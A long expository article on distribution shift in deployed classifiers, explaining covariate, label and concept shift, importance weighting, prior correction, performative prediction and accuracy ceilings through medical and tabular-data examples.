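# Distribution shift and the limits of accuracy in deployed classifiers

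## Why a classifier's test accuracy does not carry over to use

A classifier is a computer model that assigns each case to one of a fixed set of categories. Spam filters are classifiers, and so are programs that sort mammograms by whether they need a second look. Before release, developers measure how often a classifier is right on cases whose answers they already know. Its accuracy in use is usually lower, though buyers and users commonly expect it to be the same. The main reason for the drop is distribution shift, which means that the cases that arrive in use differ from the ones the developers collected. Much of the field evidence comes from medicine, where follow-up eventually shows who was ill, but the problem is not specific to medicine.

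### Training, testing and the random split

Each case has features x, such as the pixels of an image or a patient's age, temperature and blood results, and a label y, such as "cancer" or "no cancer". *Robustness quantification* (Detavernier and De Bock, 2025) defines a classifier as a function h that takes the features and returns a predicted label h(x). Many classifiers first compute a probability for each label and return the most probable one. In screening, where a missed cancer is worse than a false alarm, the operator usually sets a threshold instead, and the classifier flags every case that scores above it.

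To build h, developers gather labelled cases, shuffle them and set some aside, often a fifth, as the test set. A learning algorithm fits h to the rest, the training set. The developers then run h on the test set, and its accuracy is the fraction of its predictions that are correct. Holding cases back exposes memorisation, since a model that had only stored its training cases would do badly on new ones.

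But shuffling also makes the training and test portions alike. Both contain the same hospitals, years and scanners, in proportions that differ only by chance. The test therefore measures how well the classifier does on new cases from the same source. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, call this "a best-case scenario for AI". They call test cases in-distribution if they follow the training distribution and out-of-distribution if they follow a different one.

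A random split also leaves accidental features of a dataset in both the training and test sets, where they can inflate a classifier's score. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, examined a popular collection of about 45,000 real and fake news articles. All the real ones came from a single newswire, whose name appeared in 99% of them and in almost none of the fakes, and about 19% of the test articles were word-for-word copies of training articles. After Verma removed the name and the copies, a simple classifier built on word frequencies still reached an F1 of 0.98 on a random split, because the newswire's house style ran through everything it published. F1 combines the share of flagged articles that are fake with the share of fakes that get flagged, and a perfect score is 1. On topics absent from the training set, F1 was 0.81. On a separately built collection of political claims,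 the classifier ranked false claims above true ones barely more often than chance. A larger neural network scored higher than the simple model on the random split, but its score dropped more on the new topics.

This is one researcher's audit of one collection with unusually crude flaws, but the mechanism is general. A pattern that holds throughout the collected data appears in both the training and test sets, so testing on a random split cannot show whether a classifier relies on it.

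### The assumption behind the score

Write p_train(x,y) for the probability of drawing a case with features x and label y from the source of the training data, and p_use(x,y) for the same probability at the place of use. The accuracy to expect from h under any distribution p is

A(h; p) = Σ p(x,y) · 1[h(x) = y],

where the sum runs over all combinations of features and label, and the last term is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. A random split estimates A(h; p_train). Buyers want A(h; p_use). The estimate is sure to carry over if the two distributions are the same, and distribution shift is the case in which they are not:

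p_train(x,y) ≠ p_use(x,y).

Detavernier and De Bock note that people often ignore the problem by tacitly assuming equality.

A bigger test set does not correct for a difference between the test population and the population the classifier is used on. With 10,000 test cases and 90% accuracy, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 10,000), or 0.3 percentage points, but that precision applies only to accuracy on the test population. Similarly, the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, wrote in its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) that the retrospective tests and static benchmarks used to evaluate many AI devices are not designed to predict behaviour in changing real-world settings.

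Knowing that the data a classifier meets in use are distributed differently from its test data is not enough to predict how much accuracy it will lose, or whether it will lose any. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, studied models that predict death in hospital, using records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Models built at academic hospitals transferred to community hospitals, but models built at community hospitals did not transfer to academic ones. When two hospitals moved to a more sensitive blood test for heart damage, the researchers detected no shift. Verma's news classifier lost much of its accuracy across topics but almost none across time. Even when the two distributions are the same, patients with identical records can have different outcomes, which limits how accurate any classifier can be.

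### Where shift comes from

In a 2021 letter to a medical journal, *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues grouped the causes of dataset shift, most of which are ordinary, under technology, population and setting, and behaviour.

A classifier can lose accuracy when it is used at a new site. The *Supplement* to Finlayson and colleagues' letter cites a model for predicting the course of rheumatoid arthritis. Its AUROC was 0.91 on data from the university hospital where its developers built it and 0.74 at a public safety-net hospital. (AUROC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) That result is old and the drop is large. A 2025 review, *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury*, found that AUROC often fell by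 nearly 0.05 to 0.1 when researchers tested a model on outside patients. Over two-thirds of the studies it covered had not run such a test.

A classifier's performance can also worsen over time, even if it isn't moved to a new site. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran Google's mammography system silently at two London screening services in 2023, with a threshold set on data from 2016. The system would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. The researchers changed the threshold after about two weeks.

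New equipment can change the data even when the patients stay the same. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026, *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*) applied one threshold to images from three makes of machine in a Swiss screening programme. The classifier flagged 23.5% of the Siemens images and 5.0% of the Philips images. It caught 90.5% of the cancers on Siemens images and 65.7% of those on Philips images, though the Philips detection rate is uncertain because it is based on only 35 cancers. The lower rate on Philips images is consistent with the training data, which the vendor told the researchers came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines.

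Changes in record-keeping are easier to miss because patients and machines look the same. Finlayson and colleagues cite an analysis of insurance claims from over 18 million adults, which found that one in six diagnostic categories abruptly changed in frequency by more than 20% when hospitals switched from the ninth to the tenth edition of the international diagnosis codes. A classifier that takes those codes as inputs would register the switch as a sudden rise or fall in disease.

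Changes in staff behaviour also alter the data a classifier receives. At one Toronto hospital, the number of tests for two blood markers changed. Subasri and colleagues found that AUROC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12 under these shifts.

Finally, people react to the model itself. Researchers call this performative prediction, and *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives two everyday examples. Drivers congest a route by all taking it when a program predicts it will be fastest, and loan applicants rearrange their finances to suit a credit-scoring model. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes the effect with a distribution map D(θ), which gives the data distribution that results from using a model with parameters θ. Retraining on the new data produces a new θ, which can shift the distribution again.

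One event can cause several of these changes at once. In April 2020 the University of Michigan Hospital had to turn off a widely used sepsis alarm, built by the medical records company Epic Systems, because it was raising false alerts. COVID-19 had changed who was in the hospital and, according to Finlayson and colleagues, the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis.

### What accuracy leaves out

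In London, the mammography system recalled two to three times as many women as the human readers did, even though its per-breast AUROC was 0.98, the same as in the earlier retrospective study. Separating accuracy from three other properties helps explain this, and an invented example keeps the arithmetic simple.

Suppose a hospital uses a triage classifier to pick out arriving patients who have a certain dangerous condition. The hospital, the classifier and the numbers are all invented. The classifier has 90% sensitivity, meaning that it flags 90% of the patients who have the condition, and 90% specificity, meaning that it clears 90% of those who do not. The developers tested it where 10% of patients have the condition. Among 1,000 such patients:

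| | Has the condition | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier flags | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| Classifier clears | 10 | 810 | 820 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The classifier's accuracy is (90 + 810) / 1,000, or 90%, but half of its flags are false alarms. A rule that flagged nobody would also be right for 900 of the 1,000 patients, so accuracy alone cannot distinguish this classifier from a useless one.

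Discrimination is the ability to score patients who have the condition above patients who do not. AUROC measures it without reference to any threshold, and a rule that gives everyone the same score has an AUROC of 0.5. In London, the system still ranked the suspicious images highest, but the old threshold now fell too far down the ranking. Verma's classifier had both a poorly fitting threshold and weaker discrimination. When Verma restored the original proportions of real and fake articles in the new-topic test, F1 rose from 0.81 to 0.94, so most of the drop came from the changed proportions and the threshold. A separate measure of ranking still showed a loss of about five points.

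A classifier is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often the outcome occurs. If the triage classifier gives 50 patients an 80% chance of having the condition, about 40 of them should have it. Halving every probability would leave the ranking of patients, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged, but the probabilities would be badly wrong. Calibration may also deteriorate sooner than discrimination, which is how well the classifier ranks patients with the condition above those without it. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four clinical systems within one large healthcare organisation after release and found that calibration drifted in all of them, often before any detectable change in discrimination. Four anonymised systems are a small sample, but the finding suggests that a steady AUROC is weak evidence that a classifier's probabilities are still accurate.

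A user's trust calibration is how closely their trust in a model matches the model's reliability. It can fail even when the user does nothing differently. For example, a nurse who has correctly learned that a triage classifier is right 90% of the time will trust it too much once its accuracy drops to 75%.

### Following advice and rejecting it

Trust is an attitude, and what matters to the patient is what the nurse does. Reliance is the behaviour, measured by how often a user follows the advice. Whether following is a good idea depends on whether the advice is right, which gives four outcomes:

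| | Advice is right | Advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| User follows it | Appropriate reliance | Overreliance |
| User rejects it | Underreliance | Appropriate rejection |

Liu and colleagues draw the same table using the terms "overtrust" and "undertrust", and count how often people agree with the model. Agreement is a convenient but imperfect measure of reliance, because a nurse who would have reached the same conclusion alone agrees with the advice without relying on it.

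With only two possible answers, rejecting wrong advice yields the right one. Let a be the classifier's accuracy, f the share of right advice that the user follows, and g the share of wrong advice that the user follows. The user's final accuracy is then

a·f + (1 − a)·(1 − g).

A nurse who uses a classifier's advice selectively can still be less accurate than the classifier alone. Suppose the classifier is right for 900 of 1,000 patients, and she follows 95% of its right advice and 60% of its wrong advice. She corrects 40 of its 100 errors but overrules it 45 times when it is right, so her final accuracy is 89.5%, compared with the classifier's 90%. Complementary performance, in which person and model together do better than either alone, is hard to reach when the advice is nearly always right, because even slight underreliance (rejecting right advice) then affects many cases. Whether people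 become more selective when accuracy falls has to be tested by experiment.

### The order of the work

Suppose the triage classifier moves to a second hospital. The people responsible for it there need to find out which kind of shift has occurred, because a change in how common the condition is needs a different fix from a change in how it presents. They can then estimate how much of the lost accuracy they can recover and how much no classifier with the same inputs could recover. They have to check that estimate against local cases, both before release and for as long as the classifier is in use.

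Some errors will remain, so they also have to predict whether staff will rely on the classifier less when its accuracy falls, and whether its confidence scores and warnings will stay dependable enough under shift to guide that reliance. Training builds on that knowledge, covering first where this classifier fails and then how machine learning goes wrong in general. Then they should test staff and classifier together, because the nurse's 89.5% depends on f and g as well as on a, and f and g can't be measured by testing the classifier alone.

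## Identifying which kind of shift has occurred

When staff at the second hospital complain about the triage classifier's alarms, the people responsible for it have to find out how p_use(x,y) differs from p_train(x,y). They can't compare the two distributions record by record, because most combinations of age, temperature and blood results appear once or never. Researchers instead split the joint distribution into two factors and ask which one has changed.

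### Two ways to split the joint distribution

Any joint distribution of features x and label y factors in two ways:

p(x,y) = p(x) · p(y|x)

p(x,y) = p(y) · p(x|y)

In the hospital, p(x) is how often each kind of record appears, and p(y|x) is the chance that a patient with a given record has the condition. p(y) is how common the condition is (its prevalence), and p(x|y) describes the records typical of patients who have it and of patients who don't. The three main types of shift differ in which of these factors changes.

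| Type | What changes | What stays the same | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Frequency of each kind of record | Risk attached to a given record | More elderly patients arrive |
| Label shift | Prevalence | Records typical of sick and healthy patients | The condition becomes rarer |
| Concept shift | Risk attached to a given record | Possibly everything else | A code in the record changes its meaning |

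These types overlap. By Bayes' rule, p(y|x) = p(x|y)·p(y)/p(x), so when prevalence falls and p(x|y) stays the same, the risk for a given record also falls, unless the record determines the diagnosis with certainty. Most label shifts are therefore also concept shifts, in the broad sense of any change in p(y|x). The term "concept shift" is more useful when reserved for changes in p(y|x) that a change in prevalence can't explain, because a change in prevalence is easy to correct for.

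The vocabulary took about a decade to settle. Hidetoshi Shimodaira defined covariate shift in 2000, and the first book on the whole subject, *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), edited by Joaquin Quiñonero-Candela and others, introduced "dataset shift" as the general term. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (2012), Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues found that researchers were using half a dozen names for the same idea, and that one published definition of covariate shift contradicted the others by letting p(y|x) change. Their definitions are close to the ones above, but they call label shift "prior probability shift". For problems where the features determine the label, they also count a change in p(y|x) as concept shift only if p(x) stays the same.

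They also tied the types of shift to cause and effect. If the features determine the label, as in their example of a card user's behaviour determining whether there is fraud, it is natural to suspect covariate shift. If the label produces the features, as a disease produces symptoms, it is natural to suspect label shift. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, illustrate the consequence of guessing wrong. A cough is ordinarily weak evidence of pneumonia but much stronger evidence in an epidemic, so anyone who assumes covariate shift, under which p(y|x) is fixed, will underestimate the risk.

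### Covariate shift and importance weights

Suppose a model is right on 95% of common cases and 60% of rare ones. If 10% of the cases in the test set are rare, its accuracy there is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60% = 91.5%. At a site where 40% of cases are rare, its accuracy is 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 60% = 81%. Its accuracy on each kind of case hasn't changed, but more of the cases are now the kind it often gets wrong.

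Since only the frequencies have changed, the developers can work out the 81% from their old test set, without a single label from the new site. They give each test case an importance weight,

w(x) = p_use(x) / p_train(x),

which is 0.6/0.9, or two thirds, for a common case and 0.4/0.1, or 4, for a rare one. Among 1,000 old test cases the model was right on 855 common and 60 rare ones, and (855 × ⅔ + 60 × 4)/1,000 = 81%. They pay for this in precision. By the usual formula for effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², the 1,000 weighted cases are worth about 500 unweighted ones, because 100 rare cases now supply 40% of the estimate.

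The same weights can also be used in training. Lipton and colleagues credit Shimodaira with the idea of multiplying each training case's error by w(x) to fit the model to the mix of cases it will be used on. In the example, a mistake on a rare case would count six times as much as one on a common case.

Nobody can tabulate p(x) with hundreds of features, so the developers pool equal numbers of old and new records and train a second classifier to predict which hospital each came from. If it gives a record an 80% chance of coming from the new hospital, that record's weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4.

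Importance weighting assumes that p(y|x) has stayed the same and that every kind of case met in use also occurs in the training data. If a kind of case is missing, p_train(x) is zero and the weight is undefined. Having very few examples of a kind of case is almost as bad. If rare cases had made up 0.1% of the test set, a set of 1,000 would contain about one of them, with a weight of 400, and 40% of the estimate would depend on whether the model got that one patient right.

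Chen and Xia (2026) prove in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* that where training and target inputs do not overlap, the usual measure of concept shift can take any value, because no p_train(y|x) exists there to compare with the new one. Their replacement finds the way to move one distribution onto the other over the least total distance, which pairs each new case mostly with nearby training cases, and then compares labels across the pairs. They can estimate this quantity from labelled samples and use it to bound the error at the new site. But which cases count as nearby depends on the chosen measure of distance, and I expect reasonable people to choose differently for inputs such as a mix of blood results and diagnosis codes.

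### Label shift and prior correction

At the second hospital the triage classifier keeps its 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, but only 2% of patients have the condition, compared with 10% in the developers' test. Among 1,000 patients:

| | Has the condition | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier flags | 18 | 98 | 116 |
| Classifier clears | 2 | 882 | 884 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

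Accuracy is still (18 + 882)/1,000 = 90%, but only 18 of the 116 alarms (about 16%) are true, down from half. Accuracy is unchanged because sensitivity and specificity happen to be equal. With a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 95%, the same fall in prevalence would raise accuracy from 92.5% to 94.5% and lower the share of true alarms from 61% to 22%.

The classifier's probabilities are now too high, and Bayes' rule supplies the correction. Under label shift p(x|y) is the same in both places, so writing it out for each and setting the two expressions equal gives

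p_use(y|x) ∝ p_train(y|x) · p_use(y)/p_train(y).

The sign ∝ means that the results must be rescaled to add up to 1. For a patient with a score of 50%, the two terms are 0.5 × 0.02/0.10 = 0.100 for having the condition and 0.5 × 0.98/0.90 = 0.544 for not having it, and 0.100/0.644 is about 16%. An original score of about 84% now corresponds to an even chance of having the condition. With two classes, the correction doesn't change the ranking of patients, so AUROC stays the same, and the classifier doesn't need retraining.

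Adjusting a classifier's outputs to a new prevalence requires knowing that prevalence, which a hospital often doesn't. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, compare two ways to estimate it from unlabelled cases.

The older method estimates prevalence from the share of patients flagged. Under label shift, sensitivity and specificity stay the same, so if π is the new prevalence, the classifier should flag 0.9π + 0.1(1 − π) of all patients. It flags 11.6%, so π = (0.116 − 0.1)/0.8 = 2%. With more than two classes, the same reasoning gives a system of linear equations built from the confusion matrix, which records how often the classifier gives each label to cases of each true class. Lipton and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the true value even if the classifier is biased or badly calibrated, provided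 that label shift holds, every class seen in deployment appears in the training data, and the matrix is invertible. With two classes, the matrix is invertible as long as the classifier flags sick and healthy patients at different rates.

Small samples are a problem when the condition is rare. With 1,000 patients, the standard error of the estimated prevalence is about 1.3 percentage points, which is large relative to an estimate of 2%. With 10,000 patients, it is about 0.4 percentage points.

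Saerens and colleagues' own method uses the probabilities themselves, through a procedure known as expectation-maximisation, or EM:

1. Start from the training prevalence.
2. Correct every patient's probability with the formula above.
3. Take the average of the corrected probabilities as the new prevalence.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the figure settles.

If the triage classifier gave only two scores, 50% to flagged patients and 1.2% to the rest, EM's successive estimates would be 10%, 6.9%, 5.4%, 4.5% and so on down to 2%. Unlike the confusion-matrix method, EM needs reasonably good probabilities from the classifier.

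In a test on artificial data, Saerens and colleagues trained a small neural network on equal numbers of two classes and applied it to sets in which one class made up from 10% to 90% of the examples. When the true share was 10%, EM estimated 14.7% and the confusion matrix method estimated 18.1%, so both underestimated the change. Correcting with the EM estimate still raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% that the true share would have given. When the classes were equal, the correction made almost no difference. Tasche later showed in *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift* that both methods are unbiased in principle under label shift, so the choice between them depends mostly on calibration and sample size.

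Neither method works if its assumptions are false. Suppose prevalence stays at 10% but a new blood analyser raises the false-alarm rate from 10% to 13%. The classifier then flags 20.7% of patients, and the confusion-matrix method estimates prevalence at 13.4%. Staff would then raise every patient's probability when they should have lowered it. Similarly, it would be rash to attribute the gap in flags between makes of machine in the Swiss mammography study to a difference in how much cancer the women had.

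### Concept shift

Concept shift can greatly reduce a classifier's accuracy without changing the distribution of its inputs. In another invented example, 100 of every 1,000 patients have a certain code in their records, and a classifier flags exactly those patients. Of the 100, 80 have the condition, and so do 20 of the other 900. The classifier is right for 80 + 880 patients, or 96%.

The hospital then revises its coding manual, and the same code now stands for a different complaint. By coincidence it still appears in 100 records per 1,000, but only 20 of those patients have the condition, along with 80 of the other 900. Accuracy drops to 84%, and the share of alarms that are false rises from one in five to four in five. The number of coded records, the number of alarms and the prevalence have not changed. Every importance weight and every ratio in the prior correction is therefore 1, so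 both remedies leave the classifier unchanged.

Real coding changes are rarely this simple. The switch between editions of the international diagnosis codes changed how often many categories appeared, so the shift was visible in the inputs as well. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) points out that concept shift can also arise when people define classes relative to some frame of reference. For example, whether a salary counts as "high income" depends on the year and the country.

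Correcting for concept shift requires collecting new labels and retraining the classifier, or at least refitting it, on them. Old data may still help where the relation between features and label has not changed, but identifying those cases also requires new labels.

### What unlabelled cases can and cannot show

A hospital collects new records every day but learns the diagnoses weeks later, if at all. It can estimate p_use(x) from the records alone, which is enough to detect a covariate shift. It is usually enough to detect a label shift too, because p(x) combines the records typical of each class and changes with the class proportions. Lipton and colleagues show that under label shift, and the conditions listed above, the distribution of the classifier's predictions changes if and only if prevalence does. Staff can therefore test for label shift using one column of predictions instead of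 hundreds of features.

Label shift and covariate shift both fit the unlabelled data perfectly, so the records do not show which has happened. At the second hospital the share of patients flagged fell from 18% to 11.6%. If that is label shift, prevalence is 2% and about 16% of alarms are true. If it is covariate shift, a flagged patient is as likely to be a case as before, so half the alarms are true and prevalence is 6.9%. Following up the flagged patients would distinguish the two, since label shift predicts 18 cases among the 116 and covariate shift predicts 58. Even 30 patients would usually be enough, with about 5 cases expected under label shift and 15 under covariate shift.

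Pure concept shift is harder to identify because the features and the labels each keep their distribution and only the relation between them changes. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) gives an example like the recoded hospital. Comparing explanations of the model's predictions doesn't help either, since the same model gives the same explanations for the same inputs.

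More sophisticated alarms have the same limitation. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) describes one for tabular foundation models, which are pre-trained networks that read a labelled table and classify new rows without further training. The method briefly retrains the last stage of the network to disagree with its original predictions on a new batch while still correctly classifying a small labelled set from the original source. These goals conflict less on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones, so the error on the labelled set falls further, and the alarm goes off if it falls low enough. Across 14 datasets, the method matched or beat its rivals at detecting harmful shifts and was much less prone to false alarms on harmless ones.

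That is an advance over tests that react to any change in the inputs. But it tests the hypothesis that the new inputs come from the training distribution, which remains true in a pure concept shift. Nguyen and colleagues prove that when the hypothesis is true and the settings are fixed in advance, the alarm rate is at most α + 1/(K + 1), where α is the chosen test level and K is the number of calibration batches. With α at 5% and 99 calibration batches, the alarm would sound for at most 6% of batches after a pure concept shift, however many predictions had become wrong.

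Some researchers estimate how much a change in p(y|x) has hurt a classifier's performance without using labels, but they have to assume a lot about what has not changed. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) describes one such method, which requires that the distribution of the unshifted features, given the label and the shifted features, stay exactly the same. A hospital could rarely check this assumption without collecting the labels it hoped to do without.

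### Mixed and moving shifts

Often the proportions of subgroups have changed. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) reports that TabPFN, a tabular foundation model, scored 78.2% on average on data from Arizona but 59.9% on the group where it did worst. If that group's share grows, overall accuracy falls towards the lower figure.

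The same change can be a covariate shift or a concept shift, depending on what the record contains. Suppose that among patients with identical records, smokers have a 30% risk and non-smokers 10%, and that the hospital doesn't record smoking. If the share of smokers among these patients rises from 20% to 60%, their average risk rises from 14% to 22%. This is a concept shift because the risk has changed for patients whose records are the same. If the hospital recorded smoking, it would be a covariate shift, and reweighting the training data could correct for it.

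Prevalence can also change by different amounts in different groups. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) treats the case where a disease becomes more common at some ages than at others, while symptoms stay the same for a given age and disease status. The prior correction then needs a separate ratio for each age group, so it needs more data.

A new domain, such as another country or make of scanner, may produce inputs unlike any in the training data, in which case importance weighting fails. Prior correction also fails when a class is absent from training, because p_train(y) is zero. For example, a chest X-ray classifier from 2019 has no label for COVID-19, so it must assign those patients a different label. This also distorts prevalence estimates, because COVID-19 patients inflate the count of whichever known disease they most resemble.

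Gradual drift can be any of these types spread over time. If prevalence fell from 10% to 2% over two years, the average weekly change would be less than a tenth of a percentage point, and a hospital that compared each week with the last could not distinguish it from noise. To detect the drift, the hospital has to compare each week with a fixed reference period. Many methods for adapting to a new domain are poorly suited to gradual drift, according to *Feature-aware Modulation for Learning from Temporal Tabular Data* (2025), because they need data from the new domain in advance and treat the shift as a single jump.

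Performative shift, in which using the model changes the data, is a cause of shift and not a fourth type. The type of shift it produces depends on how people respond. *Model Transferability with Responsive Decision Subjects* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2023) describes a loan applicant with $40,000 of debt and $20,000 of savings who learns that the scoring model penalises debt twice as heavily as it rewards savings. She uses her savings to halve the debt. If people with her new finances repay as often as the model predicts, only p(x) has changed, and this is covariate shift.

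The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a lender who notices that applicants in Oxford shoes repay more often than applicants in sneakers and starts lending by footwear. Once applicants find out, they all buy Oxfords without becoming more creditworthy. Footwear then stops predicting repayment, which is a concept shift. Chen and colleagues also model a label shift, in which people copy whichever group the classifier treats well, so that group grows.

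The quantity to minimise in all these cases is the performative risk,

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(θ; z)], with z drawn from D(θ),

the average loss ℓ of a model with parameters θ on the very data distribution that its use brings about. No test before release can measure it directly, because those data don't exist yet. Retraining on the new data may eventually reach a model that is optimal for the distribution it induces, but each round costs another release and another round of responses.

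### Which kinds prevail in tabular data

Moreno-Torres and colleagues set aside shifts in which both factors change, calling them rarer and "so hard that we currently consider them impossible to solve". The best count since then suggests that such shifts are common, at least in tabular data.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, trained classifiers on census, taxi and road-accident data from one place or period and tested them on another. To split each loss of accuracy, they used a method that compares the old and new relations between features and label on inputs common to both places. It attributes that part of the loss to a changed p(y|x) and the rest to changed inputs. Their main examples were these:

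| Data and shift | Accuracy lost (points) | Share due to changed p(y given x) |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi trips, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Residential mobility, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Public health coverage, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Road accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public health coverage, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
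| Income, mostly younger to mostly older people | 11.2 | 0% |

The researchers constructed the last of these on purpose, because they had found so few natural shifts in which the inputs dominated. Among 169 pairs of places or periods with a loss above 8 points, 87.2% owed more than half of it to a changed p(y|x). (The paper's introduction gives 80%.)

This finding is based only on large losses from five datasets, most of them American. Label shift also changes p(y|x), so a simple prior correction might recover some of these losses. Liu, Wang and colleagues conjecture that the main cause is missing features, as with the unrecorded smokers. They expect the problem to be milder for images and text, where the input usually contains most of what a person would need to assign the label.

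The type of shift also affects how to choose a model. In the age example, models that did better on the old data generally did better on the new, with an R² of 0.84 (1 would be a perfect straight line). For road accidents the R² was 0.04, so the old test scores were nearly useless for picking the best model for Oregon.

Later work has mostly tested models under each type of shift without repeating the count. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) extended the tests to 7,650 pairs of places and warned that when p(y|x) changes, the old data may be uninformative about the new site. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) found that TabPFN v2 and XGBoost, a widely used decision-tree method, were both more accurate on datasets with covariate shift than on those with concept shift. However, the comparison used different datasets for each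 type of shift, and some may have been harder regardless of the shift.

*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) sorted eight tabular tasks into four with mainly covariate shift and four with both covariate and concept shift. This sorting is weak evidence of concept shift, because the four mixed tasks are exactly those where accuracy rose by more than 7 points, and a change in accuracy isn't enough to identify concept shift. Covariate shift alone lowered the accuracy of the model above from 91.5% to 81%.

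For a classifier that uses tabular data, it therefore seems wise to suspect that p(y|x) has changed until local labels show otherwise. Labels are expensive, and Liu, Wang and colleagues suggest a way to decide where to collect them. They fit one model to the old data and another to a first labelled sample from the new site, weight both towards the inputs the two places share, and look for the records on which the models disagree most. When they compared California with Puerto Rico, the models disagreed most about college-educated people in business and education jobs.

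## Working out how much of the lost accuracy can be recovered

Once the second hospital knows what kind of shift it faces, it has to decide how much to spend on repairs. Its classifier makes errors because patients with identical records have different outcomes, because some of the training labels were wrong, because it has seen too few patients of some kinds, and because the distribution has shifted. Relabelling, collecting more data and retraining can all help, but no change to the classifier can separate patients whose records are identical, which limits how much accuracy the hospital can recover.

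### The accuracy ceiling

The best possible classifier picks the most probable label for every record. For a record x it is right with probability max_y p(y|x), so its overall accuracy is

ceiling = E[max_y p(y|x)] = Σ p(x) · max_y p(y|x).

The Bayes classifier is the most accurate classifier possible for a given distribution and set of inputs.

The ceiling depends on the mix of cases, so a shift can lower it. In the earlier example of covariate shift, a model that was right on 95% of common cases and 60% of rare ones fell to 81% accuracy at a site where 40% of cases were rare. If the model does badly on rare cases because it has seen few of them, more examples could recover the whole loss. But the rare cases may instead be ambiguous, with 60% of the patients who share a record having one diagnosis and 40% the other, so that no rule can be right on more than 60% of them. If 95% is also the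 best possible on common cases, the ceiling has fallen to 81% and none of the loss can be recovered, even though p(y|x) never changed.

Recording more about each patient can raise the maximum achievable accuracy. Suppose an extra blood test splits the ambiguous patients into two equal groups, one with a 90% risk of the condition and one with a 30% risk. The best rule is then right for 90% of the first group and 70% of the second, an average of 80%, and the maximum accuracy at the new site rises from 81% to 89%.

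Concept shift can also lower the ceiling. When the invented hospital revised its coding manual, the accuracy of a classifier that read a single code fell from 96% to 84%. After the revision, 20 of the 100 patients with the code had the condition, as did 80 of the 900 without it. "Healthy" is now the most probable label for both groups, and a rule that flags nobody is right for 900 of the 1,000 patients, so the new ceiling is 90%. The hospital could in theory recover half of the 12 lost points, but only by missing every patient who has the condition.

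Nobody can calculate the ceiling directly from real data, because p(y|x) is unknown and most records appear only once. But a model trained and tested on plenty of local data gives a lower bound, since the ceiling is at least as high as any classifier's true accuracy there.

Wrong labels in a test set make the ceiling look lower than it is. If a share r of two-class labels are wrong at random, a classifier with true accuracy a will score

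a(1 − r) + (1 − a)r.

If a binary classifier is right on 95% of cases and 5% of the test labels are wrong, independently of the classifier's errors, its measured accuracy is 90.5%. Even a perfect classifier would score only 95% on those labels. If a hospital labels its cases less carefully than the developers did, part of the drop in accuracy it measures will come from its own labeling errors.

Collecting more training data is often the wrong way to recover lost accuracy. *Lecture 2*, a set of university slides by Tian (2024), gives a bound on the error at a new site that is the sum of four terms: the lowest error any rule of the chosen type could reach there, a term for learning from a limited sample, a term for changed labels and a term for changed inputs. Only the limited-sample term depends on the number of training cases, n, and it shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Four times as much data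 from the old site therefore halves that term and leaves the other three unchanged.

### What old data can guarantee at a new site

The best-known result on how much error a rule can gain when it moves comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Leaving out a term for sampling error, it is

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½·d(S,T) + λ.

S is the source, where the training data come from, and T is the target, where the rule h is used. The rule belongs to a class H, such as all linear rules on the given inputs, and ε is the error rate of h in each place.

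The divergence d measures how much source and target inputs differ in ways that rules in H can detect. Any two rules in H disagree on some share of the inputs at the source and some share at the target. The largest difference between these two shares, over all pairs of rules, is ½d. Researchers can estimate d from unlabelled records because the calculation doesn't use labels. In practice, they train a classifier to tell the two sites' records apart. If it misclassifies a share e of an even mixture of those records, ½d is roughly 1 − 2e. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) illustrates that the same two sites can have different divergences under different classes of rule.

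The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single rule in the class can achieve. If no rule does well on both, λ is large, and training at the source is a poor way to find a rule for the target.

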